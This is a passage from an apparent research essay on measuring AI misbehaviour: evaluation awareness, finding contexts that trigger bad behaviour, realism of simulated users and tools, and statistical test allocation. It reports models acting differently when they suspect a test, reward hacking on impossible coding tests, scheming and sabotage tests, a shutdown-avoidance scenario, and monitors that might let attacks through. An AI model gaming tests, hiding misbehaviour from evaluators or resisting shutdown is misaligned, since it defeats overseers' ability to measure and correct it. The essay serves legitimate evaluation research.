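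The last possibility matters more with newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't adjust the audit's results for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

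### The problem of eliciting bad contexts

Alignment researchers call the general version of this problem eliciting bad contexts. Suppose an agent behaves well in context A but would behave badly in some related context B. For example, it might report a security flaw when the code seems to belong to a test but ignore the same flaw when the code seems to be in real use. The problem is to find a method that takes A and produces B.

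In some sense the model already knows the contexts where it would behave badly, since an honest model could describe them. But a model may be behaving well in other contexts so that it gets the chance to act differently later, and then evaluators can't put much trust in its answer to a direct question. The problem is frustrating because it sounds so concrete. Evaluators only need to find a piece of text that makes the model do something bad, and they can check any candidate by running the model on it. Working out what a model knows in general is probably harder, because there may be no such check.

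A solution would be useful beyond audits. Developers often use one model to monitor another, and could search for attacks that the monitor would deliberately let through. In training methods where two models debate each other, developers could look for a strong counterargument that both models avoid.

Almost any model will produce almost any output if someone searches hard enough for the right input. Finding a jailbreak, an input crafted to get around a model's safety training, therefore doesn't show that the model has bad intentions. A good definition of a bad context would have to exclude jailbreaks, perhaps by allowing only small and natural changes to A, but there is no agreed definition yet. A model might also know that some bad context exists without being able to write it out in full.

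In the most promising proposals, researchers would search for a pattern of activity inside the model that causes bad behaviour when they switch it on artificially, and then look for ordinary text that produces the same pattern. They have versions of both steps, but not yet a method that reliably finds bad contexts. Such a method could help with EMBER's difficulty with rare failures. The pattern might grow stronger as the text came closer to B, even while the model's replies still looked fine, so its strength could guide the search before the first failure.

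## How close are simulated users, tools and scenarios to real use?

If invented cases don't resemble real ones, an evaluator can get the wrong failure rate even after putting every case in the right stratum and weighting each stratum correctly.

Suppose one stratum consists of customers disputing a charge. In real use, 30% of them argue when the agent turns them down, and the agent misstates company policy in 10% of those conversations and 1% of the others. Its real failure rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%. If only 10% of the simulated customers argue, the test gives 1.9%. Running more tests or changing the stratum's weight would not fix this, because the mix of customers within the stratum is wrong. The evaluator could put arguing customers in their own stratum, but that works only if simulated customers argue the way real ones do.

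An invented scenario may also be nastier than anything in the real stratum, or so artificial that the model identifies it as a likely test and behaves differently than it would in real use.

### How simulated users differ from people

The most direct comparison of simulated and real users comes from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study of 18 of the shop tasks, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven simulators attempt the tasks from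 1,000 real chats. Six were ordinary chat models told to act as a user.

| Measure | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Short turns | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Turns with a question | 9.8% | 18.8% (GPT-4o) | Seshadri and colleagues |
| User's words per conversation | 150 | 309 to 2,102 (six chat models) | Liu and colleagues |
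| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% | Zhou and colleagues |

Simulated customers also tend to give their name, email address and order number straight away, while real customers might just ask for help with a return. Simulated customers praise the agent more and complain less. All this makes the agent's job easier, and it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

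These studies measured success at tasks, so an alignment tester can't use them to work out how far to correct a rate of lying or rule-breaking. It seems fairly clear, though, that simulated users make some failures look rarer than they are. An agent that has all the details has less reason to invent any, and one that never meets an angry customer has less reason to cover up a mistake. Oversharing by simulated users also matters when testing how a model treats vulnerable people, who in real use often don't mention the facts that would make a careful model more careful.

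Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users overstated the agent's success on some tasks and understated it on others. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with American users. On tasks where it never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with American users. Some of this difference is probably chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs. An agent that fails a task in all five runs has usually been a bit unlucky, and would do better on a rerun with either simulated or real users.

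The simulators were also less accurate for some groups of users than for others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An evaluator who tested only with the simulator would have missed the gap in the agent's performance.

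### Do simulated users give up too easily?

People paid to play a customer can't really lose interest in the product. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A simulator received each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages.

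The simulator imitated eventual buyers well, but its non-buyers showed too little resistance, in 13.5% of their messages compared with 25.1% for real non-buyers. Real non-buyers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made its non-buyers more realistic but its buyers less so, with little overall improvement. This is a serious problem for testing whether a sales agent pressures people who have said no, because the simulated customers rarely say no.

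Newer simulators can instead push back more than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) looked at real chats in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back after 27.1% of each. It sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold.

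Luna seemed to react to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time when a judge model rated the assistant correct and 49% when it didn't. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time, so Luna objected to wrong answers about twice as often as people did. If a test with Luna counted every changed answer as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it would include many cases where the model was right to change its answer.

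Two Claude models simulating users reacted to being challenged about as strongly as real users did, but one of them pushed back after 50% of challenges. A simulator can therefore respond realistically to what the assistant does but get the overall amount of pushback wrong, or the reverse.

The choice of simulator affects some measurements much more than others. In *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy benchmark, changing the simulator left the sycophancy rates of three assistants almost unchanged, with one staying between 38% and 42%. But failure rates on the benchmark's other main measure rose steeply with stronger simulators. Trying several simulators is an easy way to check whether a result depends on the simulator, though they may all agree because they share the same faults.

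### Can better simulators fix this?

One approach is to train a model on messages from real users, as *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) did with about 344,000 WildChat conversations. Ordinary assistants playing the user rarely ended a conversation when the real user had, and the trained model, UserLM-8b, was far better at this. When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the user in coding and maths tasks, the score of the assistant being tested fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

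The researchers consider the lower score more realistic, but they had no human score on those tasks to compare it with. UserLM-8b also left out more of the information the assistant needed and often added demands. Both behaviors would lower the score even if real users don't do the same. On the customer-service tasks, Zhou and colleagues rated UserLM-8b less humanlike than GPT-4o. UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

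Evaluators can also give an ordinary model a more detailed character to play. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a persona written for the task made the simulated users' personal disclosures less realistic for all three models tested, presumably because the models tried to mention everything in it. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used profiles that included how a user writes and interacts, and its simulators' results then agreed better with human ratings, although the best profile differed between maths tutoring and document writing. Describing how a user talks may therefore help more than describing who they are.

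Realism is hardest to check in some of the conversations that matter most, such as those about mental health. *VERA-MH* (2026), a mental health test for chatbots, points out that nobody has settled what its simulated users should resemble. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues say they did not calibrate their simulated users against real patients.

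Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from each domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated ranking isn't reliable.

### Imitating the tools

An agent test also needs something to answer the agent's tool calls. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the very damage that the test is meant to predict, but rebuilding every outside service as it stood at the time is usually impossible. Williams and colleagues have a second model write the tool responses, and they give it four aids:

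1. **The original transcript.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same answer. This also reproduces outages and broken connections, which often lead to misconduct.
2. **The matching codebase.** The simulator has a copy of the code as it was when the task began, and can run commands on it in a closed environment.
3. **Past tool responses.** It can search calls and answers from other conversations to see what a given tool normally returns.
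4. **Read-only services.** It can look things up in real services but can't change them.

Suppose an agent is fixing a slow web page. It opens the same file the old model opened, so the simulator copies the file's contents from the transcript. The agent then writes a different fix and runs the tests, which the simulator can run for real on its copy of the code. If the agent next deletes a cloud file, the simulator has to make up the confirmation. It also has to record the deletion, because the read-only service will still list the file.

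The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. A judge model saw the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. This result is impressive, especially since the researchers had also been improving the judge's instructions.

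The simulated responses may still have been incorrect. For example, a simulated test might pass where the real one would have failed, leaving the agent no reason to cheat. Comparing misconduct rates is a more useful check. When GPT-5.4 was rerun on its own past tasks, its misconduct rates were similar to those in the real traffic. This comparison covers only tasks for which OpenAI had the full code.

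### Making the whole scenario realistic

Deployment simulation starts from a real conversation, but an auditing model such as Petri's has to invent the entire conversation. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt.

An audit's realism win rate is the fraction of comparisons in which a judge model mistakes the audit transcript for a real one. Each comparison pairs the audit transcript with a different real transcript, and the judge says which of the two is real. In five coding scenarios, the library raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

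This result can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 49.5%. OpenAI's judge saw two continuations of the same real task, so the task couldn't help it tell them apart. Anthropic's judge compared invented tasks with unrelated real ones, such as the first author's sessions with Claude Code, so an unusual or high-stakes task could help it identify the invented one. Each comparison set also had only 25 to 30 real transcripts.

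In one scenario, the task was clearly the main problem. The model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near 0% even with the library. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

A 50% win rate may be too high a standard for such scenarios. When the researchers compared real transcripts with one another, the judge tended to mistake harmful WildChat conversations for tests. An evaluator who discarded every scenario with a low win rate would therefore lose some of the strange and harmful situations that occur in real use. Kissane and colleagues failed to make chat audits more realistic with this kind of help, so the gains may be limited to coding for now.

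### Does it matter if a model can spot a test?

Models can recognise most traditional tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classify each one as a test or real use:

| Source of the transcripts | Share classified as tests |
|---|---|
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% |

The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

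A model that can recognize a test when asked may still never reason about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 classified every transcript from SWE-Bench, a standard coding test, as a test, but its written reasoning never mentioned being in an alignment test while it was doing those coding tasks. Its reasoning did mention this in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming (secretly working against its developers or users). Nearly all of those runs came from one test about sabotaging safety work, and several of the other scheming tests had none.

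A model may also suspect that it is being tested and behave the same way anyway. Suppose it suspects a test in 40% of test runs but never in real use. If it misbehaves 5% of the time whether or not it is suspicious, the test gives the correct rate. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when suspicious and 5% otherwise, the test gives 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%, which is below the 5% rate in real use. A test could also overestimate misbehavior if a model takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

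A good way to measure whether signs of a test change a model's behavior is to keep the task the same and randomly add or remove those signs. If the failure rate changes, the signs caused it. Comparing runs where the model was suspicious with runs where it wasn't can mislead, because models are most suspicious of dramatic situations, where they might behave differently even if they didn't suspect a test.

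Researchers can also change the model instead of the scenario. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which adjusting a model's internal activations made it act more as it would in deployment. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour, provided the adjustment doesn't also change something else, such as the model's general caution. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

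Anthropic's coding audits are fairly similar to the experiment with added and removed signs. In each scenario, researchers asked the model to fix a bug without editing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. They then checked for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. Making the audits more realistic didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, but with a wide margin of error.

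This is at most mildly reassuring. With about 50 audits in each condition, a true rise from 20% to 40% would fail to reach significance about 40% of the time. The judge still identified the more realistic audits in about two-thirds of comparisons. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure the work is real might therefore have behaved well throughout.

### Do generated scenarios differ enough from one another?

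Realistic scenarios can still repeat the same few ideas. Luong and Sanyal (2026) measured this in *REGATTA* for agents in banking, insurance and healthcare. They had three language models write 180 test suites of 30 scenarios each, for five combinations of industry and country. They then checked each suite against 25 requirements for its combination (125 across all five).

The average requirement appeared in 34% of the suites that could have included it. Sixty of the 125 requirements appeared in fewer than a quarter of those suites, and 22 appeared in none. The suites regularly tested money laundering and privacy rules but missed duties such as telling customers the annual cost of a loan.

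Generating more suites in the same way probably wouldn't have helped much. The 36 suites contained 1,080 scenarios in total. If every requirement had had a 34% chance of appearing in each suite, the chance of a given one being absent from all 36 would have been about one in three million. The models evidently kept leaving out the same requirements, even though the researchers had tried four different ways of prompting them.

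A later audit of the checklist found that 24 of its 125 items misstated the rule in force and another 46 had superseded or incorrect citations, so the results are weak evidence about legal compliance. They are still useful evidence about variety, because a financial expert checked 25 of the reported gaps and agreed with all of them.

A scenario can also mention a problem without exposing it. Luong and Sanyal planted faults in an agent, including weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit. A judge model read the suites of scenarios and predicted that they would expose 30% to 70% of those weaknesses, depending on which model had written the scenarios. When run, the suites exposed only 17% to 28%. The judge probably gave too many positive verdicts, since the expert rejected some of those and none of the negative ones.

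Evaluators can fix the first problem by writing the list themselves and asking for scenarios for one item at a time, instead of asking for 30 varied ones. For the second, they can run each scenario on an agent with a known fault and on the same agent without it, and keep the scenarios that distinguish the two agents.

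## How should a fixed number of tests be divided among strata?

The best way to divide a fixed number of tests among strata depends on whether evaluators mainly want an accurate overall failure rate or a close look at the contexts where the model fails most.

### The stratified estimate

Suppose stratum i has weight Wᵢ, and an evaluator runs nᵢ randomly chosen contexts from it and sees xᵢ failures. The stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

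W₁(x₁/n₁) + W₂(x₂/n₂) + …,

with one term for each stratum. If the true failure rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, the variance of the estimate is

W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …

The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. The formula squares each weight, so an imprecise estimate for a stratum with 1% of the weight adds little error to the overall estimate.

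Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of real use, so a stratum with 9% of the weight gets 9% of the tests. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the variance by giving each stratum tests in proportion to

Wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

The square root is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result, so a stratum gets more tests if it is larger or its results vary more. When failures are rare, results vary more as the failure rate rises.

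A bad split makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the estimate is right on average for any split with at least one test per stratum. Random draws within each stratum give an unbiased estimate of its average, and the weights combine those estimates correctly. The proof assumes that the evaluator fixes the split without looking at the results.

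### An example with 10,000 tests

Suppose a model's use consists of ordinary chats (90%, with a failure rate of 0.01%), long personal conversations (9%, failing 0.1% of the time) and long agent tasks (1%, failing 2% of the time). These contribute 9, 9 and 20 failures per 100,000 contexts, so the true overall rate is 38 per 100,000. An evaluator with 10,000 tests could divide them in several ways:

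| Method | Ordinary chats | Personal conversations | Agent tasks | Standard error per 100,000 | Expected failures in agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 9,000 | about 900 | about 100 | 19.5 | 2 |
| Proportional | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 19.4 | 2 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 16.5 | 67 |
| Neyman | 6,795 | 2,148 | 1,057 | 13.2 | 21 |
| Half proportional, half equal | 6,167 | 2,117 | 1,716 | 13.5 | 34 |

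Proportional allocation is hardly better than ignoring the strata. A random sample already has about the right mix of strata, and proportional allocation only removes chance differences in that mix, which account for about 1% of the variance here. Nearly all the rest comes from whether a given context happens to produce a failure, which is mostly chance even in agent tasks.

Stratifying helps much more with diagnosis than with estimating the total. Neyman allocation cuts the standard error by about a third, which random sampling would need almost 22,000 tests to match, but the 95% margin is still about 26 either side of 38. The expected number of failures in agent tasks rises from 2 under proportional allocation to 21 under Neyman allocation, or 67 under equal allocation. Proportional allocation includes only 100 agent tasks, so there is a 13% chance of seeing no failures in them. If a new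 model's failure rate in agent tasks rose from 2% to 3%, the expected number of failures would rise from 2 to 3 under proportional allocation, too small a change to notice, and from 67 to 100 under equal allocation.

I prefer the compromise in the last row because it doesn't require knowing the failure rates.

Each stratum gets at least half the tests it would get under either proportional or equal allocation, so the standard error is at most 41% higher than under the better of the two. In this example, the standard error is close to that of Neyman allocation, partly by luck.

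The standard errors in the table use the true failure rates, which a real evaluator doesn't know. Under equal allocation, the ordinary chats have a 72% chance of producing no failures. If that happens, the evaluator would estimate a total of about 29 per 100,000 and calculate a standard error of only about 5.5 from the observed rates. But zero failures in 3,333 chats is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.09% at 95% confidence, which would add 81 per 100,000 to the total. An evaluator should report an upper limit for any stratum without failures instead of treating its rate as zero.

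### Neyman allocation without the failure rates

Neyman's rule depends on the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure. *Position* (2025) proposes running a small pilot, estimating how variable the results are in each stratum, and dividing the remaining tests by Neyman's rule. This is sensible when failures are common, but it can allocate the tests very badly when failures are rare.

Suppose the evaluator starts with 300 tests in each of the three strata. There is about a 72% chance that only agent tasks produce failures. The other two strata then appear to have no variability, so the rule puts all 9,100 remaining tests into agent tasks. With that split, the estimate has a standard error of about 55 per 100,000, nearly three times that of simple random sampling.

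*TS-Neyman* (2026) warns that a rule that relies on early estimates can also assign too many tests to strata that look variable only by chance. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced split.

A simple precaution is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each stratum's pilot results. If the pilot found six failures in agent tasks and none elsewhere, the final split would then be roughly 8,800, 900 and 300, with a standard error of about 16. The evaluator could also reasonably start from the previous model's failure rates, as long as every stratum still gets a minimum number of tests.

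To predict where results would vary, Liu and colleagues had a smaller, cheaper model answer every question in a benchmark ten times, then grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed. On one benchmark, the squared error was about 91% of random sampling's with either equal or proportional allocation, 84% with their approximation to Neyman allocation, and 83% with Neyman allocation based on the true variability. In the 10,000-test example, Neyman allocation has 46% of random sampling's squared error, because the failure rates there differ by a factor of 200. Liu and colleagues also used questions whose answers a program can check, which is much easier than judging whether an agent misled its user.

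Neyman's rule in this form assumes that every test costs the same. If costs differ, the evaluator should divide each stratum's share by the square root of the cost of one test in that stratum. In the example, the rule gives one agent task for about every six ordinary chats. If an agent task costs 100 times as much as a chat, the ratio becomes one for every 64. An evaluator may want more agent tasks than this if failures in them do more harm.

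### Oversampling and reweighting

Equal and Neyman allocation both give agent tasks a larger share of the tests than they have of real use. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each result in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Under equal allocation, a failure in an ordinary chat counts as 2.7 failures and one in an agent task as 0.03.

Evaluators can also oversample contexts with a warning sign. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

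A twofold difference sounds useful, but it does little for the overall estimate. Suppose 10% of conversations carry the warning sign. When failures are rare, Neyman's rule follows the square root of the failure rate, so the evaluator should sample these conversations only about 1.4 times as heavily as the others. This gives the same precision as random sampling with about 1% fewer tests. Even if the share of flagged conversations were ideal (about 41%), the saving would be only 3%. The sign has to be much stronger to make a real difference:

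| Failure rate in flagged contexts, relative to the rest | Tests saved if 1% are flagged | Tests saved if 10% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 10 times | 4% | 22% |
| 100 times | 40% | 67% |

Importance sampling takes the same idea further for very rare failures.

The warning sign is more useful for finding examples. If 10% of conversations are flagged, reading only those would turn up about 1.8 times as many violations per conversation as reading at random. Sheahan used it to find problems nobody was tracking. In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request and ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted entire rows. The problem became clear only when the user complained about the lost data. But a user's mood often worsens after the bad reply, so an evaluator can't always use this sign to choose contexts for a new model. The sign will also miss failures that users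 enjoy, such as flattery.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing tests on 17 language models that classify code, for example by whether it contains a security vulnerability. Most of the methods used a score for how likely the model was to be wrong, and the researchers tried seven such scores. They picked 200 tests at a time and repeated each experiment 30 times.

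The table shows four of the methods on two of the three tasks. The ranges cover the seven scores, and the errors are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Method | Error, duplicate code | Failures found | Error, vulnerabilities | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 41 | 3.4 | 77 |
| Strata spread across the range of scores | 1.9–2.3 | 39–42 | 2.8–3.3 | 76–77 |
| Strata with Neyman allocation | 1.9–5.7 | 40–51 | 2.9–5.9 | 66–79 |
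| Riskier inputs more likely to be chosen | 8.5–11.3 | 71–97 | 12.5–16.7 | 68–94 |

Favoring risky inputs often found many more failures but gave much worse estimates of accuracy, even after reweighting. Reweighting counts a failure ten times if the method was a tenth as likely as random sampling to choose that input, so a few such failures can ruin an estimate. Neyman allocation did well with some scores and worse than random sampling with others. Spreading the strata across the whole range of scores was more reliable, but only modestly better than random sampling.

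These models were wrong in between 1% and 58% of cases, so the exact figures won't apply to alignment failures that occur a few times in 100,000. But the goals of estimating the failure rate and finding failures will probably still conflict. An evaluator with enough tests should use one sample to estimate the rate and a separate set of tests to look for failures.

### The software-testing debate

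Software engineers have argued about a similar choice for decades. In partition testing, they divide a program's possible inputs into groups and test at least one from each, while in random testing they ignore the groups. Surprisingly, simulations in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) suggested that random testing may often be more effective for the effort it takes.

In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) reran the comparison. In one version, there were 25 groups with one test each. Each group had a 2% chance of having a failure rate near 100%, and otherwise had a failure rate below 5%. On average, 32 random tests were as effective as the 25 partition tests, so random testing could be the better choice if dividing the inputs took much work. Changing the numbers made little difference. Partition testing had a clear advantage only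 when more tests went to groups where failures were likely. They therefore suggested concentrating tests on suspicious parts of a program, such as those with a history of failure or those written by the least experienced programmer.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out the conditions under which each method does better. The chance of finding at least one failure with n random tests is

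1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the overall failure rate. With partition testing, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ¹(1 − p₂)ⁿ² …,

where n1, n2 and so on are the numbers of tests in each group. Partition testing can therefore be worse if it puts the tests in the wrong groups. Suppose that, in the 10,000-test example, only the ordinary chats ever fail. Random sampling and proportional allocation each have a 59% chance of finding a failure, but equal allocation has only a 28% chance.

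Proportional allocation is the safe choice for an evaluator who has no idea where the failures are, but it is rarely the best choice for one who has some idea. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reports a proof that it is the only split that never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) argues that some earlier conclusions against partition testing were wrong.

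The surprising results of the 1980s came largely from simulations in which the tester could not use the groups to predict where failures were likely. AI evaluators are often better informed. If earlier models failed 200 times as often in long agent tasks as in ordinary chats, it would be silly to give agent tasks only 1% of the tests.

### Operational profiles and uncertain weights

Hamlet and Taylor also objected that passing a partition test gives little reason to trust a program in everyday use. If a program passes one test in each of 100 groups, we can have high confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Supporting a claim about reliability takes many more tests, and they have to reflect how people use the program.

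Software engineers describe that use with an operational profile, which gives how often each kind of demand occurs in the field. It plays the same role as the target distribution in an alignment test. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks follow the operational profile. At 38 failures per 100,000 tasks, the chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is about 68%. The method assumes that each task starts afresh, so it doesn't cover agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

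The profile can be hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues point out that a new product has no record of use, that use changes over time, and that different customers use the same software differently. These problems also apply to AI models, so an evaluator should often treat a weight as a range.

If agent tasks in the 10,000-test example make up somewhere between 0.5% and 2% of use, with ordinary chats making up the difference, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 28 to 58 per 100,000. This is true even if the evaluator knows every stratum's failure rate exactly. More tests can't narrow this range, but better usage data can, and accurate weights matter most for strata whose failure rates differ most.

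Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a formula for turning a usage log into such a range. If m of the M entries in the log belong to a stratum, its expected weight lies between

m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s),

where s sets how much influence the evaluator's starting assumptions have. With s = 2, one agent task in a log of 100 sessions gives a range of 1.0% to 2.9%. With 100 agent tasks in 10,000 sessions, the range is only 1.00% to 1.02%.

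This range covers different starting assumptions but does not account for chance variation in which sessions are in the log. If 1 of 100 logged sessions is an agent task, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 0.03% to 5.4%. An evaluator with a short log should use this wider interval.

Tunctürk and colleagues also examined how an uncertain weight affects the estimated failure rate of a system in which three models vote on a chemical's hazard warnings. They first assumed that chemicals with a single warning made up 20% of use, then let that share vary from 5% to 35%. This widened the range of possible failure rates from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from testing the models on only nine chemicals, so more tests would have reduced it more than a better usage log.

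### Covering every pair of values

An evaluator with no usable weights can at least make sure that the tests include a good variety of combinations. A pairwise covering design includes every pair of values from different dimensions at least once. For three dimensions with two values each, four tests are enough:

| Test | Access | Approval | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read-only | Every action | All work |
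| 2 | Read-only | None | One fails |
| 3 | Write | Every action | One fails |
| 4 | Write | None | All work |

Every pair appears, including write access with a failed tool. But the design never combines write access, no approval and a failed tool, so it would miss an agent that does damage only when all three occur together.

The savings are much larger for the 115,200-cell grid described earlier. A pairwise design needs at least 120 tests, because the grid's 12 types of user and 10 task domains form 120 pairs and each test can include only one of these pairs. Those 120 tests, perhaps with a few more, can also cover the other 700 pairs.

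The design does not guarantee that any particular triple is tested. The grid has 7,740 triples, and each test includes 20, so 120 tests can include at most 31% of them. Covering every triple would take at least 960 tests, one for each combination of a user type, a task domain and one of the 8 tool setups.

Testing a pair once also doesn't show that it is safe. Ordinary software often fails every time it is given a bad combination, but a model may fail only occasionally. If a pair causes a failure in 8% of runs and appears in six tests, there is about a 61% chance that none of them will reveal it. Running each of the 120 combinations 300 times would take 36,000 runs, roughly a thousandth of what the full grid needs. This would make a failure that depends on two values much easier to find, but the evaluator would still need weights to estimate how often it occurs in real use.

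## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

The ways of dividing tests described so far all require at least a few observed failures. If a model gives a terrible reply to one message in a million, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day would produce about 2,500 terrible replies, but 10,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of showing one. Evaluators can still try to estimate such a rate by extrapolating from the contexts where the model comes closest to failing, or by deliberately making the failure common and then correcting for that.

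### Rare contexts and unlucky draws

A failure can be rare because it needs an unusual context, or because it is an unlikely draw in an ordinary one. The elicitation probability separates the two. It is the chance that one fixed context produces the failure when the evaluator samples the model again and again. The overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability across the target distribution, so two very different models can have the same rate. Suppose two coding agents each delete the wrong files in one session in 100,000:

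| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts where it can fail | 1 in 50,000 | All |
| Elicitation probability there | 50% | 0.001% |
| Chance of a failure in 100,000 contexts, one run each | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of a failure in 1,000 contexts, 100 runs each | 2% | 63% |
| Chance that a rerun repeats the failure | 50% | 0.001% |

An evaluator who only wants the overall failure rate should use as many different contexts as possible, because rerunning the same 1,000 contexts would nearly always miss agent A's problem. Once the evaluator finds a failure, rerunning that context is the quickest way to tell the agents apart. The evaluator should then search for similar contexts if it is agent A, but needs a way to bring out unlikely actions in ordinary contexts if it is agent B.

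Real models are usually a mixture. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely reply, but when it gave 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. If the judge model wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, false alarms alone would produce a figure of 63%. But the same judge flagged replies from Olmo-3-7B for only 17.9% of the requests, so false alarms probably explain little of Llama's figure.

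Small changes in wording also changed these probabilities greatly. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was below one in a million, but one of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask the same question in their own words.

### Extrapolating from the worst contexts

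Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast the worst context in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Their Gumbel-tail method works like this:

1. Draw a sample of contexts, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. The direct way is to sample many replies and count the failures.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A p of 0.0001 becomes −2.22, 0.001 becomes −1.93 and 0.5 becomes 0.37.
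3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out the share of contexts that score at least as high. This is 1 in 1,000 for the top context and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log(share) = aψ + b.
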